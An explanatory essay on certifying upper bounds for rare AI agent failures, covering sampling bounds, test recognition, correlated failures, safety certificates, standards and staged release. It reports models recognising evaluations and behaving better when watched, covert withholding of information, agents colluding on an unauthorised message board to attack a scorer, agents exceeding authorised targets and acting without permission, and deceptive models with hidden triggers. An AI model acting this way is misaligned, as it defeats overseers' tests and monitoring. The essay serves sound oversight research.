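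The general guarantee behind the Good-Turing estimate is too loose for very rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a version in which the estimate from *N* samples is within 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*) of the true value, with confidence 1 − *γ*. For a million samples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.005, more than 1,000 times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ bound from the 3/*p* rule. Shrinking the margin to 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take nearly 3 trillion samples. The 3/*p* rule is tighter because it covers a single event that was defined in advance and never occurred in the test.

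Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer AI developers a tighter bound. It works like a series of bets that the next session will show no new type of failure. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a 10% chance of a new type and stakes half their money on each session. A session with nothing new multiplies their money by 1.05, and a session with a new type multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance were 10% or more, the odds would not favour the developer, who would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. Reaching it therefore rules out a 10% chance with 95% confidence. This takes 62 sessions if nothing new appears, and each new type cancels the gains from about 12 sessions.

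The full method averages over many stakes and starting times. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop once it is low enough, whereas extending an ordinary test after an unwelcome result weakens its confidence level. The agent has to stay the same throughout, so that the chance of a surprise can only fall as the list of known types grows.

Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. The chance of seeing a new type began near 15% and fell slowly. Showing that this chance was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, because new types kept appearing. Using a cheaper judge, corrected by occasional checks against reliable labels, reduced the reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

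This method also needs at least as many sessions as direct testing. Even if nothing new ever appears, the winnings grow too slowly to rule out a chance of one in a million in fewer than 3 million sessions. The result also depends on what counts as new. Only the first failure is new if all harmful actions belong to a single category, and every failure is new if no two count as alike. Li and colleagues suggest calling a failure new if the developer's existing remedies would not have dealt with it, which at least ties the categories to a decision.

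### From the test's distribution to deployment

All these estimates apply to the distribution that the tester sampled. A fuzzer generates inputs by its own rules, so a residual risk of one in a million means one in a million generated inputs. Users may send a failure-causing input far more often than the fuzzer does, and an attacker who knows of one can send it every time.

For the same reason, the Good-Turing estimate cannot detect failure modes that an accelerated test misses. If an amplified model produces 124 failures, and two types appear only once, the next amplified failure has about a 1.6% chance of being a new type. Most of the deployed model's failures could still be of other types, as they were for some of ALE's targets.

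The bound carries over to deployment if every kind of input is at most *B* times as common there as in the test. The chance of a failure from an unreached mode is then at most *B* times as high, so with *B* equal to 10, the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ becomes 3 × 10⁻⁵. When the exact ratios are known, Li and colleagues can improve on this limit by weighting each new failure as in importance sampling. A tester who wants to oversample difficult tasks can keep *B* at 10 by drawing a tenth of the sessions from real use. But if a kind of input occurs after release and never in the test, *B* is infinite and there is no bound.

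*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from conditions that never appeared to those that appeared too rarely to support a reliable judgement. This could help a developer decide where a system should decline to act, though it too requires samples that represent deployment.

### Systems that recognize a test

Even a perfect copy of the deployment inputs would not be enough if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 real tasks, but detects nine in ten test tasks and never fails in those. In 100,000 test tasks, the tester should expect one failure instead of ten. This raises the chance of seeing no failures from a negligible level to 37%.

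Recognition affects an acceleration factor in the same way. Suppose a tester sees no failures in 3 million trials with a supposed factor of 1,000:

| Share of tests the model recognizes | True acceleration factor | 95% upper bound on the normal failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 in a million |
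| All | 0 | None |

A stronger test can be less informative, because harder inputs are often more artificial and so easier for the model to recognize as tests. If raising the supposed acceleration factor from 100 to 1,000 also raises recognition from 50% to 99%, the true factor falls from 50 to 10. Recognition also weakens the evidence from natural trials. If the model recognized 90% of the million trials in the central example, the limit on unreached modes would be 3 × 10⁻⁵.

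A test can also overstate the failure rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions will have no consequences. Overstating the rate is safer for a certificate than understating it, but it does not help in comparing two models.

Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect in a 2025 study of training against scheming. The training cut covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. However, the models' written reasoning often showed awareness that they might be in an evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its situation is real.

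System cards from 2026 report that such awareness is common and increasingly hard to detect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, and that these were "not always verbalized". *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activations indicated that it privately considered that it might be in a test.

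A model that mentions tests less often may still recognize them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but he expected later models to recognize more tests and mention them less.

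Small models also have some ability to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. In every one, a simple calculation on the activations distinguished tests from other inputs, with a best score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the one family whose training stages were available, the signal was present before any fine-tuning and grew stronger during it.

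In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic's post about what appears to be the same test, points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. If those runs provide no evidence, the upper bound on Astra's failure rate doubles. If Astra also recognized the test in the other half without writing it down, the test provides no bound. Six days after publication, OpenAI added to its system card that readers should interpret an absence of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

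A tester can leave out every trial in which the model's words or activations suggest that it recognized the test, and calculate the bound from the rest. This bound can still mislead, because the remaining trials may be the least tempting ones. A better check is to change how aware the model is of being tested, by editing the scenario or the activations, and compare the failure rates. If the rate rises as awareness falls, the developer should discard the original acceleration factor and measure it again under the least recognizable conditions available. If nobody can make the tests hard to recognize, running more trials will not make the certificate valid.

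### Failures that come together

The 3/*p* rule also assumes that trials are independent, an assumption that can fail badly for AI agents. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' conduct in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

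If those agents were independent, 700 failures in 1,200 trials would put the chance that an agent joins at 58%, plus or minus three percentage points. But they shared a model, a task and a message board. If the incident is counted as one trial with one failure, it is consistent with any chance of a repeat from 2.5% to 100%. If all 1,200 agents had behaved well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.25% for independent agents but 95% for a single trial.

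Most tests lie somewhere in between, and the effective sample size says where. It is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the test. For groups of *m* trials with a correlation *ρ* between the outcomes of any two in the same group, statisticians divide the total number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For one group of 1,200 agents with no failures, this gives approximately:

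| Correlation between two agents | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 546 | 0.55% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in everyday use, but it removes more than 90% of the evidence. Running many separate groups helps far more than enlarging each one. Even so, 1,000 groups of 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much evidence as about 9,900 independent trials, so testing all 1.2 million agents would support a failure-rate bound of 3 in 10,000.

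A developer cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures. If failures have occurred, the developer can check whether their counts vary more than independent counts would. Pan and colleagues found twice the expected variation in Waymo's monthly disengagements, so the 224 events carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. Without failures, the developer could measure the correlation between near-misses, although serious failures may be more strongly correlated. Otherwise, the safe choice is to count each group of trials that share an environment as a single trial.

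The attack also suggests a failure mode that tests of single agents would never reach, because it depended on agents communicating. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. A failure that arises from the test itself may have a different rate in ordinary work, and nobody can derive that rate from the number of agents involved.

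Correlation also changes what a certified rate means. At a rate of one failure per million tasks, the 700 failures in 700 million tasks could be isolated, or 700 agents could fail together on a single day. If failures are worse when they coincide, the claim needs a second limit, on how often many agents fail at once.

### The best case for certification and the best case against

Random sampling is the first reason to think that a poorly understood system can be certified, because it requires no understanding of the system. The 3/*p* rule holds for any system and any kind of failure, as long as the trials represent deployment. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a new type of failure falls towards zero as testing continues, provided that the possible outputs could in principle be listed. Developers can also copy an AI system and run it millions of times. For known failures, accelerated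 estimates have mostly agreed with direct counts where anyone could compare them.

The Alignment Research Center extends this case to a model that hides its intentions. Such a model will probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act harmfully during a test, whereas a harmless model would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. The center therefore expects a rough estimate to be enough to tell them apart. The estimate also might not require a failing input. A red team's method of writing prompts defines a distribution of prompts, and an analyst who understood the network's structure could estimate the chance that the method would eventually succeed, even if it never had.

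However, none of this is fast or dependable enough yet. A chance that falls towards zero may fall very slowly, and sampling alone is still too slow for a target of one in a billion. Estimates based on a network's structure can be badly wrong. The center describes a two-layer network whose first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no value and whose second layer recalculates it and checks that the two results match. They always match, but an analysis that handles the layers separately treats the two values as unrelated coin flips and predicts a match half the time. Accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, so the center hopes only to use as much information as the training process did. A deceptive model might also misbehave only on a particular input that no tester can produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

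The opposing argument is that unknown failures put a floor under the failure rate that testing can certify, however well the test is designed. However long a test lasts, a system can have a failure mode too rare to appear in it, and a tester cannot show that the acceleration reaches a mode nobody has seen. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating from measurable rates still applies. The problem is worse if the system can recognize tests, because a long record without failures might mean either that it is safe or that it can tell when it is being tested. Li and colleagues accept part of this argument, conceding that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an undetectably rare event can do unlimited harm.

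That rules out certifying that a system will never fail, but certification only requires a bound on the failure rate. A developer who needs fewer than one failure in 100,000 uses can accept an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the rate of failures that acceleration misses. If separate controls also limit the cost of each failure to $1 million, these missed failures add at most $3 to the expected cost of each use. This argument depends on representative trials that the system does not recognize as tests, and on controls that still work when the system fails. It is persuasive for a coding agent with narrow permissions, but nobody has yet answered the objection for a system with broad powers and a target of one failure in a billion uses.

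## Writing the certificate and keeping it valid after release

A certificate usually has to combine several tests, because no single test covers every way the system can fail. Before testing, the developer divides the permitted failure rate among the ways of failing, then finds an upper bound on the rate of each and adds the bounds. The developer must also divide the permitted chance that the certificate is wrong, so a certificate at 95% confidence can rest on five bounds that each have a 1% chance of being wrong.

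For the coding agent, the permitted rate is 10 serious failures per million tasks. As before, suppose that the agent can do serious harm only with credentials for certain systems, which an ordinary program issues in at most 2% of tasks. The developer tests the agent on isolated copies of these systems, which behave like the originals except that their commands never time out. Timeouts therefore need a separate test:

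| Way of failing | Evidence | Permitted per million tasks | Upper bound per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program issues credentials that it should withhold | No errors in 5 million replayed requests | 1 | 0.9 |
| The agent mishandles a deletion command that times out | 500 timeouts in a million logged tasks; no failures in 1,500 injected timeouts | 2 | 1.7 |
| Any other serious failure in a task with credentials | No confirmed failures in 20,000 test tasks | 7 | 6.7 |
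| Total | | 10 | 9.3 |

Five estimates in this table could be wrong by chance, so each has to hold at 99% confidence. At that level, the 3/*p* rule becomes 4.6/*p*, which gives the first bound directly. The second bound combines a timeout rate below 555 per million tasks, estimated from the logs, with the share of timeouts that the agent mishandles, which is below 0.31% based on the injections. Multiplying these two limits gives 1.7 per million.

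The last bound has to account for failures that the judge misses. A judge that flags 80 of 100 known failures catches at least 69% of similar ones, at 99% confidence. With that correction, the bound from the 20,000 tasks is about one failure in 3,000 tasks with credentials, or 6.7 per million tasks overall. It also covers failure modes that nobody has listed. This bound gets the largest allowance because its trials take the most resources to run. Halving the bound would take another 20,000 long tasks, while the access program could process another 5 million requests overnight.

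### Assumptions without a number

Some doubts remain that no sample size can reduce. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call these doubts "defeaters" and sort them into two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the argument, such as evidence that the 100 known failures are all unusually obvious. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a log of the agent deleting a customer's data without credentials. The assessor records each doubt and the evidence that resolves it.

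If the assessor can put a probability on a doubt, such as a 2% chance that injected timeouts are misleadingly easy, the confidence drops from 95% to 93%. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe the general problem of calculating confidence from such doubts as very much a research topic, and in many cases assessors can only judge whether a doubt is still significant. Those assumptions belong in the certificate in words. A short certificate for the agent could read:

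> Version 4.2 of the agent, with the model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards listed in the annex, causes a serious failure in fewer than one task in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The upper bound is 9.3 failures per million tasks. A serious failure is a completed action of severity 7 or higher that the user did not explicitly request. The claim covers tasks like those employees gave the agent in September 2026 and excludes deliberate attacks. It holds only while the access program issues credentials in no more than 2% of tasks. The bound assumes that the agent cannot do serious harm without these credentials, that it behaves in tests as it does in real work, that test tasks fail independently, that injected timeouts resemble real ones, and that the judge spots new failures as often as known ones. The assessor has not assigned probabilities to these assumptions. The annex gives the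 evidence for each one, along with the tests, the number of trials and the calculation. The certificate expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes any listed component, the tasks change materially, new evidence undermines an assumption, or monitoring reaches a stopping limit.

### Rates in established safety standards

Other industries also combine numbers with unquantified judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the working life of all aircraft of one type. That life is about 100 million to a billion flights averaging 90 minutes, so the rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour. For software, certifiers rely on the quality of development. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that careful examination of the design can justify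 confidence that few or no faults remain, and that a feasible amount of testing can then support a low failure rate.

They consider that level of understanding currently infeasible for machine learning. They recommend surrounding a model with simpler guards that engineers can check by conventional methods. The program that issues the agent's credentials is one such guard.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets bands of failure rates for four safety integrity levels. One scale applies to functions that operate at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to functions in frequent or continuous use:

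| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand, rarely used functions | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The coding agent works continuously, so its target of 10⁻⁵ per task is more fairly compared with the hourly scale than with the per-demand scale, where it looks like the best figure. If a task takes an hour, the target is 10⁻⁵ per hour, at the weakest edge of level 1. For software, the standard mainly prescribes development methods for each level, so following the level 3 methods does not show that a program achieves the level 3 failure rate.

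ISO 26262, which covers electronics in cars, sets a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most critical functions. The target covers random hardware failures but not software design faults. Targets for nuclear protection systems are easier to test because these systems act so rarely. Demonstrating a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, like the one at Sizewell B, takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure.

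Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, the developer chooses safety targets and defends them in a structured argument. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, also relies on an argument, which covers the training data and the model's development. The coding agent's certificate could fit into such an argument, but neither document would supply its target of one in 100,000.

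### What AI developers and regulators ask for

Such an argument is usually called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

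According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover this stage of training, not deployment. They call for monitoring that catches a high share of harmful actions, and for thresholds that block a run when models recognize tests. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for gaps in the safety case and write a dissent, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI also needs a plan to pause all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

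In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that they work by listing risks. A bound from direct testing partly addresses that worry, as long as the model does not recognize the tests.

OpenAI also states its release conditions in words. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of a highly capable model be "sufficiently minimized" before deployment. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers the policies of twelve companies, describes their purpose as keeping risks at "an acceptable level".

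European law comes closer to requiring numbers. For uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, providers will have to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose themselves in advance. For the most capable general-purpose models, the accompanying code of practice allows risk estimates in words or figures. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these rules and a Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

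None of these requirements sets a maximum rate for rare failures. A developer could still offer one, and some claims that outside assessors now examine would be easy to restate as maximum rates. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess inside OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If monitors known to catch at least half of subversion attempts had watched 10 million internal tasks and found none, the rate of attempts would be below 0.6 per million tasks, at 95% confidence.

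### Which changes void the evidence

Pan and colleagues want the reliability argument itself to list the changes that trigger new tests of the affected parts. Les Chambers, a systems engineer, takes a stricter view in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He argues that changing one line of code or one number in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. As an example, he cites a single faulty firewall rule that took down a large part of the web in July 2019 through the internet company Cloudflare.

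For an ordinary program, engineers can sometimes show that a change has no effect on the claim. If someone changes the colour of a progress bar, they can trace what the code touches and keep the evidence. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a change to a model's weights, which may affect its answer to any prompt. For the coding agent, the developer could use these rules:

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence to keep |
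|---|---|---|
| Model weights or system prompt | All tests of the agent, including injected timeouts | Replayed requests to the access program; the collection of test tasks |
| A tool | Timeout rates, injections and test tasks that involve the tool, and any others where its presence could change the agent's choices | Tests of parts that cannot use or see the tool |
| Users or types of task | The share of tasks with credentials, and results for any new type | Results for tested types, reweighted to the new mix |
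| Access program | Replayed requests | Tests of the agent, if it receives the same credentials and messages |
| Another safeguard | Tests of the complete system that relied on it | Tests of the unchanged agent without that safeguard |
| Judge | The judge's catch rate and its verdicts | Recorded outputs, which the new judge can grade |

Reweighting works only for task types that have enough test results of their own. If the developer ran 50 database tasks among 20,000, those 50 are too few to give a useful bound on the failure rate for a new customer who requests only database tasks. When the model's weights change, the old failures remain useful as test cases, but passing them does not restore the certificate, because the new model may fail on other tasks.

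Some agents also change without an update from the developer. An agent that stores lessons from its work may act differently after 1,000 tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version that needs new qualification tests. A simpler option is to reset the agent's memory after each task. If users need the agent to keep its memory, the developer has to test it with memories as old and large as those it will have in use, and the certificate should limit their age and size.

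### Releasing in stages

A developer can collect more evidence by releasing the system to a few users first and expanding only if monitoring finds no serious failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then by outside users, with a safety review before each move. Employees can report problems quickly, but their work may differ from that of outside users, so results from the employee stage do not automatically apply to the next.

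Suppose a system has the same certificate as the coding agent but many more users. The developer expands its use to totals of 10,000, a million and 100 million tasks. Past failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that the monitor catches at least half of all serious failures. If it finds none in *n* tasks, the upper bound is 3.7/(0.5*n*), or 7.4/*n*, with at least 95% confidence:

| Total tasks at the end of the stage | Bound on entering the stage, per million | Expected failures during the stage at that bound | Bound from monitoring if it finds no failure, per million |
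|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 740 |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 100 million | 7.4 | 730 | 0.074 |

The first stage adds almost nothing to the certificate, though it may reveal a gross mistake. The second slightly improves the bound, with up to 10 expected failures. The third could improve it a hundredfold, but a system exactly at the bound would cause about 730 serious failures if nobody stopped it. The steps from one stage to the next are very large for the evidence behind them. If a system completed one stage without a failure, an observer with no useful prior belief would give it only a 1% chance of completing the next without one.

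Bloomfield and Rushby describe smaller steps, which they call bootstrapping. In their example, assessors who start out 95% confident that a system has no faults can use 10,000 hours of failure-free testing to support 100,000 hours of operation. Each year's experience then supports the next year's operation. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that early users face a greater estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable. An AI developer without such prior confidence cannot use this tenfold step and needs to limit the harm in some other way.

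One way to limit failures after release is to pause the system at the first confirmed serious failure. If the monitor catches half of failures immediately, the first one it catches will on average be the second to occur, so the developer should expect no more than two failures before a pause, whatever the failure rate. At a million tasks a day and 7.4 failures per million, each day of delay in pausing adds about seven more. The developer should also limit how many copies run at the same time, since a pause comes too late if hundreds of agents fail together.

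This rule will pause many good systems. A system that fails once in 10 million tasks has a 99% chance of triggering a pause in the last stage, and one that fails once in 100 million has a 39% chance. After a pause, the developer could repair the system and restart the count for everything the repair affects. If the rules written before release allow it, the developer could instead keep the same version and include the failure in the calculation. With one confirmed failure in 100 million tasks, the bound would be 0.11 failures per million tasks.

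The correction for missed failures depends on an accurate estimate of the monitor's catch rate. The developer can keep checking that rate by mixing records of known failures with live records, without telling the reviewers. Users' complaints provide a second check. Suppose the monitor finds eight moderately serious failures, users report ten, and four appear in both groups. The monitor caught four of the ten that users reported, so if the two detect failures independently, its catch rate is about 40% and the true total is about 20. If both tend to notice the same obvious failures, the monitor's real catch rate is lower and the total is higher.

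Blocked attempts can give an earlier warning than completed failures. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. If safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, attempts will be 100 times as common as completed failures. The developer can set a separate stopping limit for attempts, and the count will usually reach that limit before anyone suffers serious harm.

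### What the record of driverless cars can establish

Driverless cars are the clearest example of learning from a gradual release. Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 were enough to compare injury crashes with human benchmarks. If human drivers cause an event once in a million miles, they would be expected to cause about 57 over that distance, and a count half as large would be strong evidence of an improvement. Deaths are so much rarer that the expected number at the human rate is only 0.6. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate.

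A larger fleet can shorten the wait. Chambers' message includes an exchange about the RAND Corporation's calculation that measuring a death rate to within about 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of continuous driving by 100 test cars. Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that the RAND researchers wanted to know how to justify mass operation before it begins, and that a fleet of 100,000 already is mass operation.

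The target may also be stricter than the human average. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused those 320. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. Demonstrating a rate 100 times better would take about 27.5 billion test miles without a death.

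The miles also come from many versions of the software. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of the 56.7 million miles, the newest would have driven only 5.7 million. The whole record is evidence that the company tends to produce safe versions, but the next one could still be unsafe. Repairs between versions are still worth making, since Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and correcting faults significantly improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect.

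Strigini points out that regulators can see that most large airliner types have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be one of the rare types whose design faults kill many people before engineers find them. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft with decades of service, and regulators grounded it in 2019 after two fatal crashes. If 20 successive versions of a system have all met their target, and we treat them as a random sample, we can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of such versions meet it.

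In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company's head of safety systems said the new model had performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI discovered this because it tested the new version separately.
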